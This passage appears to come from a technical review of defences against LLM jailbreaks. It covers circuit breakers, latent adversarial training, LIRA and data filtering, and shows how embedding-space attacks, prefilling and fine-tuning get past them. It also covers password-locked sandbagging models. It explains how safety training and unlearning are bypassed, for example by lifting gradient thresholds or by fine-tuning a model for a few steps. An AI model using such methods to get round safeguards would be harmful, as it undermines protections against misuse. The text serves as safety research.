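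In an appendix, Xhonneux and colleagues report embedding attacks on the trained models and the originals. When the attacker had to stay within the ε used in training, the trained models resisted better than the originals. Without a limit, the attacker's loss fell to zero on every model, which means that all of them could be made to agree to any of the harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues took this as evidence that training had not merely made the gradients useless, but they measured only the opening of the answer.

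Two months later, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied the perturbations to hidden activations instead of the input, a method called latent adversarial training (LAT). Their attack perturbs the activations at four layers, only at the request's token positions, and limits the length of each perturbation vector. It pushes the model towards a harmful answer and away from a refusal, and training does the reverse. They expected this to generalise better than training on perturbed inputs because hidden layers represent text more abstractly.

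Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent adversarial training (LAT) with refusal training and with the embedding-space training of Xhonneux and colleagues. On Llama 3 8B, the combination lowered the attack success rate from 48.8% to 6.8% for prefilling and from 19.7% to 0.9% for GCG. Refusal training alone lowered these rates to 13.5% and 3.9%. They did not run an embedding-space attack on the finished models and left such tests to future work, so it is unclear how well LAT protects against soft prompts.

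### Giving harmful activations a common destination

RR pushes harmful activations away from their original direction but does not control where they end up. The defence that Simko and colleagues published in June 2025 also gives them a destination. It uses a triplet loss, a method from face recognition that compares one point's distances to two others. For a harmful text, the loss is

Lₕ = ReLU( d(h′, p) − d(h′, h) + m )

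Here h is the original model's activation, h′ the new one, and p the average of the new activations for the harmful texts in the same training batch. The distance d combines straight-line distance with the angle between the vectors. The loss is zero only when h′ is closer to p than to h by at least the margin m, which was 1,500. If h′ is 300 from p and 1,000 from h, the loss is 800. If training moves h′ to 2,000 from h while keeping it 300 from p, the loss is zero.

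A second triplet loss keeps harmless activations close to their original values and away from p. Harmful activations therefore gather in one region, separate from the harmless ones. Simko and colleagues show that the RR loss is a special case of their loss, without the terms that create this separation.

Simko and colleagues also trained a version with harder examples. Zou and colleagues had deleted some requests to avoid refusal activations. Simko and colleagues instead inserted a small module at a random layer and trained it to make the model answer harmfully. This internal attack produced about 30% of the harmful activations used in training.

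The table gives the results of the embedding-space attack on Llama 3 8B, counting only the most harmful of six answers to each of 41 requests. RepBend is another defence derived from RR.

| Defence | ASR, HarmBench classifier | ASR, StrongREJECT | Mean StrongREJECT score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.2% | 81.9 |
| RR | 90.2% | 29.3% | 30.6 |
| RepBend | 73.2% | 39.0% | 39.0 |
| Triplet | 65.9% | 12.2% | 14.6 |
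| Triplet with internal attack | 75.6% | 4.9% | 8.7 |

Both judges rate the triplet defences as more robust than RR. By StrongREJECT's count, the attack succeeded on five requests against the plain triplet model and two against the version with the internal attack. That difference is only three requests, and under the HarmBench classifier the attack succeeded more often against the version with the internal attack. The classifier's high figures may again come from affirmative openings followed by nonsense.

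The ranking of the defences also depended on the attack's settings. Under one setting, the ASR measured by StrongREJECT was 20% on RepBend and 2% on RR. Under another, it was 2% on RepBend and 12% on RR.

On Mistral 7B, the triplet defence's advantage over RR nearly disappeared. Its ASR was 34.2% under StrongREJECT, compared with 41.5% for RR, a difference of three requests, but under the HarmBench classifier its ASR was higher than RR's, at 97.6% compared with 85.4%. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that trying more settings and making more attempts per request might produce high success rates on their models too.

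A more recent defence based on internal representations had the same weakness. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that its activations for harmful requests have a different structure from those of another, frozen model. This is meant to stop prompts optimised on one model from working on another, and it reduced the ASR of such prompts to 1.1% or less on all five models tested. An embedding-space attack run directly on the protected models still succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests on the two largest, which have 14 billion weights. The defence did better on the smaller models. Wertheizer and colleagues say that Schwinn and Geisler's July 2024 re-evaluation showed this weakness in all defences based on representations, but it tested only RR.

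### Training how a model represents instructions

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) argue that defences should act on the instruction instead of the answer, because a defence trained on some forms of harmful answer may miss others. Their method, LIRA, trains a model to represent a disguised harmful request the same way as a plain one, which it already refuses. A successful defence therefore produces an ordinary refusal, whereas RR tends to produce gibberish.

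For each harmful request, they prepare a plain version b and a version m with an added text that bypasses the model's safeguards. They then minimise

L = KL( P₀(r | b) ‖ P(r | m) )

averaged over many requests. P₀ is the original model, P the model in training and r the original model's refusal. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A second term of the same kind keeps the model's behaviour unchanged on text it already handles well.

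The model could satisfy this objective by recognising the harmful request as before and switching to a refusal at the last moment. To prevent this, Easley and Farquhar block the gradient paths through which the answer's tokens would directly update the weights, so the weights change only through their effect on the instruction's tokens. They report that LIRA was markedly less effective against embedding-space attacks without this step, but give no figures.

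The extended version, AdLIRA, adds an adversary inside the network by alternating two training phases, with five defensive updates for every attacking one. The defensive phase trains the middle third of the layers with LIRA. The attacking phase freezes those layers and trains the first third to bring back the original harmful answers, which reveals representations that the defence missed. While LAT finds a separate perturbation for each example, within a fixed distance, AdLIRA's attack changes the weights of the early layers, so the same change has to work for many requests. Its training also penalises disturbing harmless text.

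Easley and Farquhar tested both versions with an embedding-space attack that changes the vectors of the request instead of adding new ones. The attack runs for 500 steps and targets the first 16 tokens of a harmful answer. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a separate category for nonsense, which made it less likely to count such output as a success. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Defence | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
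|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 95.3 | 93.8 | 86.9 |
| Gradient difference | 93.9 | 57.8 | 89.8 |
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 93.7 | 65.6 | 52.3 |
| LIRA | 75.0 | 40.6 | 18.1 |
| AdLIRA | 49.2 | 28.1 | 9.6 |

Ordinary instruction tuning means the model as its developer released it. Gradient difference is a simple method that makes harmful answers less probable while preserving harmless ones. Gradient difference did better than RR on Llama, and RR gave almost no protection on the larger Gemma model. The figures don't measure the RR models that Zou and colleagues released, because Easley and Farquhar trained their own. They searched for a good learning rate for RR, which makes the comparison fairer.

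AdLIRA did little harm to the general performance of the two larger models. Neither refused any of the harmless test requests, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by −0.2 and +2.2 points. On Gemma 2 2B, where the attack success rate was lowest, the MMLU score fell by 5.9 points.

Easley and Farquhar also provide evidence against RR's assumption that a harmful activation is disrupted once it is orthogonal to the original. They trained models to give the same harmful answers with and without a secret trigger, while keeping the activations in the two cases as different as possible. The answers were identical even when the cosine similarity between the activations approached 0 or −1. This shows that orthogonal activations can lead to the same harmful text, but not how often that happens after RR, because the models were trained to behave this way.

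### What "full control" of the embedding space meant

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports in its main text that AdLIRA prevents about half of the attacks on Gemma 2 9B even when the attacker has full control of the embedding space. According to an appendix, however, embedding-space attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods" without a further restriction.

The two statements are compatible because "full control" refers only to the number of dimensions. The attacker may change all 3,584 entries of each vector, but before every update the attack sets any gradient entry smaller than a threshold (0.000002 for Gemma 2 9B) to zero. The ASR of 49.2% therefore applies to an attack with this threshold. Without it, AdLIRA fails like the other defences.

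Such a small threshold can matter because the attack adds up many small effects. A request of 20 tokens has 71,680 input numbers. If every gradient entry were 0.0000019, the restricted attack could not change the input, but signed steps of 0.1 would each lower the loss by about 0.014. If the gradient stayed the same, 500 steps would lower the loss by nearly 7, making the target about 900 times as probable.

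Easley and Farquhar call the threshold small because the entries of different token embeddings usually differ by more than 0.025. That difference is a distance, whereas the threshold applies to gradient entries, which measure how much the loss changes per unit of movement. The comparison therefore does not show how much the threshold weakens the attack. They do not report the share of gradient entries that the threshold removes, which would be more informative.

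The threshold also makes the result sensitive to gradient size. If a defence shrinks the gradients, more entries fall below the threshold and the ASR drops, even if an unrestricted attacker would succeed just as easily. Schwinn and Geisler avoided this problem in 2024 by using only the gradient's sign. The restricted attack still succeeded on 95.3% of requests to the unprotected Gemma 2 9B, so it is not weak in general. But the gap between 95.3% and 49.2% could reflect smaller gradients as well as better protection, and Easley and Farquhar do not report each model's gradient sizes.

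For the same reason, the three columns of the table are hard to compare. The threshold for Gemma 2 2B was five times as high as for the 9B model, which may explain some of the smaller model's apparent robustness.

### What a limited attack can measure

Limiting the attacker lowers success rates from nearly 100% to a range where defences differ. Researchers can then vary the limit to see how much control an attacker needs.

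Easley and Farquhar varied the share of each vector's dimensions that the attacker could change, from 1/32 to all of them. On Gemma 2 9B, an attacker who could change every dimension succeeded less often against AdLIRA than an attacker limited to 1/32 did against RR or ordinary instruction tuning. This comparison is more informative than a single attack success rate, although the gradient threshold applied throughout.

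The smallest share, 1/32, still leaves an attacker 112 numbers per vector, or 1,792 bits at 16 bits each. With an attack resistance of 20, in the middle of the range that Fort measured on smaller models, that is enough to control about five output tokens per vector. A ten-token request would then control about 50 tokens, three times as many as the attack's target contains, so it is unsurprising that the weaker defences failed even at this share.

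Image researchers usually limit how far an attack can move the input, and Xhonneux and colleagues limited embedding attacks the same way. Easley and Farquhar rejected a distance limit after examining successful unrestricted attacks, whose vectors had almost the same length and direction as the original embeddings. For comparison, a vector moved by 5% of its length at right angles to itself still has a cosine similarity of 0.9988 with the original. A distance limit would therefore have to be very small to separate good defences from bad ones.

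A limit on steps or attempts measures an attacker's effort more directly than a limit on distance or dimensions. Simko and colleagues allowed only six runs per request and did not restrict distance or dimensions. Their 4.9% therefore applies to an attacker who gives up after six runs, and is weak evidence about one who tries a hundred.

An attacker who has the weights can avoid all of these limits by removing the gradient threshold, using every dimension and continuing to run the attack. Lifting the restriction on Easley and Farquhar's attack raises its success rate to nearly 100%, so the restricted version cannot be a strict upper bound on what attackers can do, which is how they describe their attack.

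The embedding-space attack's success rate is also not a guaranteed upper bound for text-only attackers. The attack succeeded more often than the text attack in the same study, which reached 1.5% against AdLIRA on Gemma 2 9B. But the text attack also relied on gradients, and the study left out attacks that paraphrase the request, a type that had succeeded more often than the embedding-space attack in the original tests of RR on Mistral.

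Neither Simko and colleagues nor Easley and Farquhar report how much computing time an unrestricted attack needs with and without their defences, so the extra computing time an attacker with the weights would need is unknown.

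## What the attacks show about deep refusal

Unrestricted soft prompts have defeated RR and every defence that Easley and Farquhar compared with it. This may show that refusal in these models is only superficial, depending on what "deep" refusal means. Researchers use the word "deep" for three different properties.

### Refusal beyond the first tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measures depth by position in the answer. The paper calls safety training shallow if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few output tokens. A model with deep safety training can still refuse after beginning a harmful answer.

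The difference follows from how a language model assigns a probability to a harmful answer h₁ … hₙ:

P(h₁ … hₙ | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make a whole answer very unlikely by reducing only P(h₁ | x), the probability that the model starts with h₁. Suppose this probability is 0.001, but the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.9 once h₁ is in place. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009. An attacker who prefills h₁ raises this to 0.9.

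Qi and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. On harmful answers to 330 requests, each refusal-trained model's token probabilities differed from those of its pretrained version far more at the first few tokens than later. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer gave an ASR of 42.1% on the refusal-trained Llama 2. They also tested the pretrained models, which had no safety training, by beginning their answers with stock refusal phrases. The most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma.

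Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers rarely refuse halfway through a harmful one. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never incurs a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening. Qi and colleagues therefore trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal after up to 100 tokens. With 40 prefilled tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG's ASR fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a more recent method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

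### Refusal built into internal representations

Refusal can also be deep in the sense that it depends on how the model processes harmful content internally. Tests of the output can't establish this, because training on words and training on activations can both produce low compliance rates. Llama 2 with the extra training by Qi and colleagues, which used words, complied with 4.5% of prefilled requests. Llama 3 with RR, which used activations, complied with 3.3% in the original circuit-breaker evaluation. The tests differed, so the comparison is loose.

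A model halfway through a harmful answer may also represent the answer as harmful without this affecting the next word. Chat models use special tokens to mark the start of the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting these tokens partway through an answer and reading the activations there. A simple classifier could use these activations to tell harmful answers from harmless ones, and it separated them more clearly as the answers got longer. The activations at the last ordinary token gave a much weaker signal. For refusal to be deep in this sense, the model's representation of harm has to control its output.

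### Absence of the harmful capability

In the strictest sense, deep refusal means that the model can't produce the harmful content at all, either because its weights don't contain the knowledge or because they do but no input gets it out.

RR aims to build refusal into a model's internal representations. If it works, it should also protect the later parts of an answer. Zou and colleagues go further and claim that RR removes "intrinsic model hazards", meaning the ability to produce harmful outputs. They don't claim that training deletes the knowledge, so the natural reading is that no input can elicit it. They are more cautious in the caption of the paper's opening figure, where they write that circuit breaking "impedes traversal through a sequence of harmful states", which allows for such states to remain.

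### The argument from the attack

The July 2024 result supports an argument against this strongest claim:

1. The attack changes only the input, so the model's weights are the same before and after it.
2. With some inputs, the protected model writes harmful content.
3. The harmful content comes from the weights and not from the input.
4. The protected model therefore still has the harmful capability, and an attacker can avoid the rerouting.

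People who make this argument informally tend to leave out the statement about where the content comes from, but the conclusion depends on it.

Soft-prompt attacks add trained parameters to the model at its input, even though the weights stay the same because the attacker computes gradients only for the input vectors. Chen and colleagues describe these attacks as an extreme case of prompt tuning, in which the attacker trains on a single request instead of a whole task. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama 3 8B contains 81,920 trained numbers, more than half as many as a rank-16 adapter for one of the model's large weight matrices.

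One genuine success is enough to show that some input produces harmful content. Disputes about judges can lower the 100% success rate that Schwinn and Geisler reported, but not to zero. Even by StrongREJECT's stricter scores, Simko and colleagues succeeded on 12 of 41 requests against Llama 3 with RR. Human red teamers also obtained harmful answers with ordinary text.

The existence of an input that produces a harmful output is a poor measure of a model's capability, because almost any model may have such an input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) examines surjective networks, which can produce every possible output given a suitable input. That includes every harmful output, whatever the network's safety training. But the paper also points out that the identity function, which simply returns its input, is surjective. It can output any instructions that someone feeds into it, yet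 it contains no knowledge of its own. A network can also be dangerous without being surjective, since the outputs it can't produce might all be harmless.

### Whether the soft prompt supplies the answer

The main objection to the argument is that an unconstrained soft prompt is too powerful to be informative. It has two parts.

If soft prompts can steer any model into a harmful answer, a successful attack doesn't show whether the model's refusal is shallow or deep. Suppose the attack worked on every model with shallow refusal and on 98% of those with deep refusal. A success would then raise the odds that a model's refusal is shallow by only about 2%. The actual results are close to this example, as Schwinn and Geisler reached 100% attack success on every model they tested, with or without RR.

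The harmful content might also come from the soft prompt itself, which has room for far more text than a typical answer contains. Chen and colleagues showed that this can happen when they elicited random strings and facts that a model had never learned. They think their findings apply to jailbreaks as well as to unlearning.

In a jailbreak, however, the target only agrees to the request and restates it. Schwinn and colleagues used an even less specific target in one of their unlearning experiments, about fictitious authors, with the same generic opening for every question. The optimiser can't store an answer that neither the attacker nor the target provides.

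Some information enters in other ways, but very little of it concerns the answer. The gradients come from the model, so whatever they contribute was already in the weights. The starting text that Schwinn and Geisler chose contained no harmful instructions. They also used a judge to pick the best of 20 outputs, which supplies at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, while specifying a single token from Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 17 bits. If a protected model writes a long, detailed and correct answer under these conditions, the details must come from its weights.

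The attacks show that a model has kept its harmful knowledge only if the answers they produce are correct. A model forced to agree may invent the rest of its answer, and the HarmBench classifier does not test whether instructions would work. The best evidence against invention is the Harry Potter experiment, which had known answers, but it used an unlearned Llama 2. Neither Schwinn and colleagues nor Schwinn and Geisler made a comparable check on a model with RR. Llama 3 very likely keeps its harmful knowledge after 150 steps of adapter training, but the attack results alone do not prove it.

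### Better tests of what the attack reveals

One reply to the objection is to compare the effort needed to break each model. If an attacker needs a much stronger attack on the protected model than on the original, the defence has had some effect, even if both attacks succeed.

Chen and colleagues tried this with unlearning by counting the soft-prompt vectors needed to produce each text, and found no significant difference between models. When they raised the limit from 3,000 optimisation steps to 10,000, one or two vectors were enough for every text. They also trained a classifier to tell soft prompts optimised on the base model from those optimised on a model that had learned the text. It fitted its training examples but gave no clear result on prompts from the unlearned models. The problem was again the target, because optimising for the complete text takes the same work whether or not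 the model knows that text.

A better comparison would use a target that omits the content and count the steps or attempts needed to get a correct answer. Nobody has reported this for RR. The closest result comes from Simko and colleagues, whose attack succeeded about half as often on Llama 3 with RR as without it. This suggests that RR adds resistance, but they measured harmfulness, not correctness.

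Another reply is to restrict the attacker. Later tests showed that limits on gradients or attempts reveal differences between defences that all fail against an unrestricted attack. Tests with these limits can show that one defence is harder to overcome than another, but they can't show that no input will defeat a defence, because that claim also covers the inputs that the restriction excludes.

The clearest way to test whether a capability survives RR is to use controls. A researcher could run the same attack, with a generic opening as its target, on three models: the original, the version with RR, and a model that never learned the content, for example because its developers filtered the training data. The attack should get agreement from all three. The rest of the third model's answer should be made up, so its rate of correct answers would show how often made-up answers are right by chance.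 If the model with RR did about as well as the original, the capability would clearly have survived. If it did no better than the third model, this attack would have failed to recover the capability, although a different attack might still succeed. The comparison models in the July 2024 test can't serve as the third model, because nothing suggests that their training data left the content out.

### How an attacker gets around the rerouting

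The last step in the argument is that the attacker avoids the rerouting, which could happen in two ways. The soft prompt could produce activations that RR never trained the model to change, so the circuit breaker doesn't act. Or the circuit breaker could act, but the later layers could still turn the changed activations into a harmful answer.

There is some evidence for both. In the multi-turn attacks Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the earlier conversation made the activations for a harmful answer look less harmful, which is consistent with the circuit breaker not acting. But in the models Easley and Farquhar trained, orthogonal activations did not always prevent the output.

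Schwinn and Geisler did not examine activations, so it is unknown whether the circuit breaker acted during their attack. If it did not, RR's training data was too narrow, and more varied data might help. If it acted and the model still gave the harmful answer, making activations orthogonal is not a reliable way to stop harmful output, however good the data.

### A circuit-broken model that resisted most interventions

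Le, Tan and Williams-King provide evidence on the other side in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026). They studied sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, by trying to recover the abilities that password-locked models conceal. These models answer correctly only if the prompt contains a certain password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations is often enough to unlock one.

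These models are useful here because the researcher knows they have the capability. The questions are also multiple-choice, so the answers are easy to check.

Le and colleagues unlock a model by changing its activations. They first find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the average activation differs between honest and sandbagged answers. They then replace each activation h with

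h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

where t is the average position of the honest activations along v. If v is (1, 0), h is (3, 4) and t is 10, the result is (10, 4). The intervention sets one coordinate to its honest value and leaves the rest alone. Le and colleagues call this reference-grafting and apply it at up to five layers.

Recovery is the share of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy that a method closes. If a model scores 10% when locked and 90% when unlocked, a recovery of 75% means a score of 70%. On eleven ordinary password-locked models, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning.

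They then applied RR to a small Qwen model that was already password-locked, training it to reroute its activations whenever the password was missing. Grafting now recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than with no intervention. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. More flexible transformations of the activations and a universal soft prompt each recovered at most 2%. One of the transformations restored the honest position along v almost exactly but still recovered nothing.

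The capability was present throughout, and Le and colleagues describe it as "gated, not destroyed". With the password, the model's accuracy was within four percentage points of the base model's, and removing the RR adapter restored the ordinary password lock.

The experiment suggests that RR can control a model's output through its internal processing strongly enough to withstand several methods that defeat a simpler lock. It also suggests that a model may still have a capability when such methods fail to elicit it.

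Le and colleagues say the failure occurs because the rerouting happens on every forward pass, so later layers undo any fixed change made earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because all of a network's weights, including those of the ordinary password lock, act on every forward pass. More probably, the rerouting depends on the input and is spread over many layers, so no single change corrects it for every question.

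### Results on other circuit-broken models

The result only partly carried over to a different model. Le and colleagues repeated the test on a circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released with an earlier benchmark. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model preferred. Much of the text the model wrote freely was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they required coherent answers.

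Which figure matters depends on the purpose. An evaluator can learn a lot about whether a dangerous capability exists from a correct letter followed by nonsense, but someone who wants usable instructions needs the coherent text.

Three months later, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested two pairs of locked Mistral models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. In each pair, one model started from the base version and the other from the instruction-tuned version. The table shows the models' percentage accuracy after each intervention.

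| Intervention | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | With circuit breaking, base | With circuit breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

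These figures are accuracies, so they are not directly comparable with the recovery figures from Le and colleagues. They still show that circuit breaking did not make the base model generally resistant. A prefilled phrase alone brought its accuracy to 60.8%, and both kinds of fine-tuning worked better on it than on the version with only a password lock. The instruct model was much harder to unlock. Random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so prefilling may only have stopped that model from deliberately choosing wrong answers.

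The effect of circuit breaking on a locked model varies greatly with the model and how it was trained. Fine-tuning failed on one small Qwen model, which is weak evidence that RR resists fine-tuning in general. As in July 2024, the failed intervention may only have needed better settings.

### Why a universal soft prompt can fail where individual ones succeed

The near-zero recovery that Le and colleagues found with a universal soft prompt is compatible with Schwinn and Geisler's 100% success rate, because the two results concern different claims. Schwinn and Geisler optimised a separate soft prompt for each request, which shows that every request in the test has some soft prompt that works. Le and colleagues looked for one soft prompt that works on all questions, and such a prompt may not exist even if each question has its own.

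The distinction fits how RR probably works. If the rerouting depends on the input, an attacker who optimises for one request has to get around it only for that request, while a universal prompt has to work for all requests. Le and colleagues limit their result in the same way and cite the July 2024 attack as an example of a stronger attack optimised for individual requests.

A universal prompt was also the right choice for multiple-choice questions. An individual soft prompt optimised to produce the letter B will make the model answer B whether or not it knows the answer. The target letter contains all the information in the answer, which is two bits when there are four options. A universal prompt tested on new questions can't contain their answers, so it avoids the objection that the prompt supplied the information.

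RR does not block all universal soft prompts. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* reports a single soft prompt with a 95% success rate against a circuit-breaker model. The tasks also differ, since a jailbreak needs only an answer that a judge considers harmful, while an attack on a locked model must elicit a correct one.

### Which claims the attacks refute

Some inputs lead a model with RR to produce harmful output. Anyone who can set the input vectors can find them with the embedding-space attack, and human red teamers found them in ordinary text. A lower measured ASR would not show that no such inputs exist, since a single real counterexample disproves that claim.

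A weaker claim is that few texts lead to harmful output and that they take a long time to find. The embedding-space attack is little evidence for or against this claim. A soft prompt does not correspond to any text, so its success doesn't show that a text with the same effect exists, or how long it would take to find one.

The circuit-broken Qwen model illustrates the weaker claim. A password, which is a short piece of ordinary text, restores nearly all of the model's accuracy, but the interventions that Le and colleagues tried without it recovered little. The model's trainers deliberately built in that password. Nobody chose which texts get past the defence in Llama 3 with RR, and their number and location are unknown.

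Rarity alone would not make such texts hard to find. There are about 2³³⁹ possible prompts of 20 Llama 3 tokens. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰ worked, 2²³⁹ would still work, and an attacker with a good search method needs just one. The difficulty depends on the search method. RR made ordinary GCG far less effective but barely slowed down Crescendo, so the weaker claim holds only against some search methods.

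## What the attacks mean for releasing model weights

People who use a model through a chat window can't submit a soft prompt, so the 100% attack success rate reported in July 2024 matters little for a hosted model. The provider also doesn't have to rely on refusal alone, because it can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts and replace the model when somebody finds a weakness.

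Anyone who downloads the weights can avoid these controls by running their own copy without the filters and feeding in whatever vectors they like. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they can also fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, remove code that prevents harmful uses or undo the safety training. The developer can't see this happening. It can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but it can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry a defining feature of open-weight risk in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

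### Soft prompts compared with tampering

An attacker with the weights can also tamper with the model by changing its weights or activations to remove its safeguards. A soft prompt helps this attacker only if it takes less computing time, data or effort than tampering.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted how many passes through the network their attacks on versions of Llama 3 8B needed.

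| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| PAIR | 1,920 | 0 |
| Universal soft prompt | 600 | 600 |
| Fine-tuning | 1–16 | 1–16 |

The table overstates the advantage of fine-tuning, because one fine-tuning pass could process up to 64 texts, but anyone with enough computing power to optimise a universal soft prompt probably has enough for a short fine-tuning run. A soft prompt may still be quicker for a single question, since optimising one for a single request took a second or two in the 2024 experiments. For many questions, fine-tuning once is less work, and on Llama 2 it worked about as well as a universal soft prompt.

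Soft prompts need less data than fine-tuning for compliance, because the attacker only has to write an affirmative opening instead of obtaining examples of harmful answers. But fine-tuning needs only a few such examples, and Tse and colleagues point out that an attacker can get the safety-trained model to generate them.

Tampering is clearly more persistent than a soft prompt. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama 3 8B takes up only about 164 kilobytes, so it is easy to share, but it works on one model and needs software that accepts vectors as input. A tampered model works in any ordinary chat program. Many people lack the skill to tamper with a model, but they can use one that a more capable group has published with its safeguards removed. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction between skilled and unskilled users more important than what either group can do alone.

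Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, while a soft prompt with a generic target mostly draws on what the weights already contain. A soft prompt is therefore convenient for an attacker who has the weights, but rarely necessary.

### Undoing circuit breakers by fine-tuning

Che and colleagues tested how well RR withstands tampering when developers use it for unlearning. They applied RR and seven other methods to Llama 3 8B to suppress biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing scores 25%. Of their eleven attacks, five used text, one used a soft prompt and five changed activations or weights. All the attacks were universal, so they could not supply the answers to individual questions.

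Before attacking, they scored each unlearning method with the formula

S = [ (B − B′) − (U − U′) ] / (B − 0.25)

where B is the original model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, U its average score on three tests of general usefulness, and B′ and U′ the same figures after unlearning. A score of 1 means that the model has fallen to guessing on the biology questions and lost nothing else. RR lowered biology accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and usefulness by about 0.01, which gives (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96, the best score of the eight methods.

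*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as finding that circuit breaking is the state of the art for tamper resistance. But the score was measured before any attack, and the models rank differently after tampering. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio, in per cent, for some of the models.

| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
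| Original Llama 3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Text attacks hardly improved the RR model's score, but the best tampering attack recovered about 91% of the lost accuracy. Only two of the eight methods were worse at resisting tampering. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, resisted best, but the model's score for conversational ability fell from 7.8 to 1.2 out of 10. The model could barely write fluently, so its resistance is of little practical use.

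Fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of accuracy on every method that had kept the model useful. Che and colleagues report that this took at most 16 steps, although their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. On six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 excerpts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

Such excerpts are unlikely to have taught the models the answers, so the knowledge may have been in the weights all along. But O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from better guessing. Better guessing could explain much of the effect of a single step, but it can't easily explain how the RR model reached 66%.

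The study also gives providers of hosted models a reason to run these attacks, because tampering can reveal weaknesses that a future text attack might exploit. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of 65 models, and soft prompts tended to succeed on the same models as text attacks. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models, including the public Llama 3 model with RR, using harmful requests instead of biology questions. Tampering broke all of the safety-trained models, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and of text attacks.

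### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

RR tries to block access to knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

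They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with only post-training defences. The fine-tuning runs that restored the RR model's accuracy in the earlier study used at most about 205,000 tokens, roughly 1,500 times fewer. The ratio is only a rough guide because the models and test questions differ, but it suggests that recovering hidden knowledge is far easier than teaching a model what it never learned.

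O'Brien and colleagues also trained circuit breakers on an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning that model on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no biology data, soon made the circuit breakers ineffective. The same training left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. A company that fine-tunes a circuit-broken model on its own documents might therefore remove the protection by accident.

Circuit breakers helped where filtering failed. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example through a search tool. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a passage containing the answer. Filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breakers did not. Combining the two defences also improved resistance to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on internal activations.

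A staged attack defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tested, including the combinations. The attacker fine-tunes the model and then supplies the relevant passage in the prompt. They note that a model adds less in this case, since someone who can find the passage could read it themselves.

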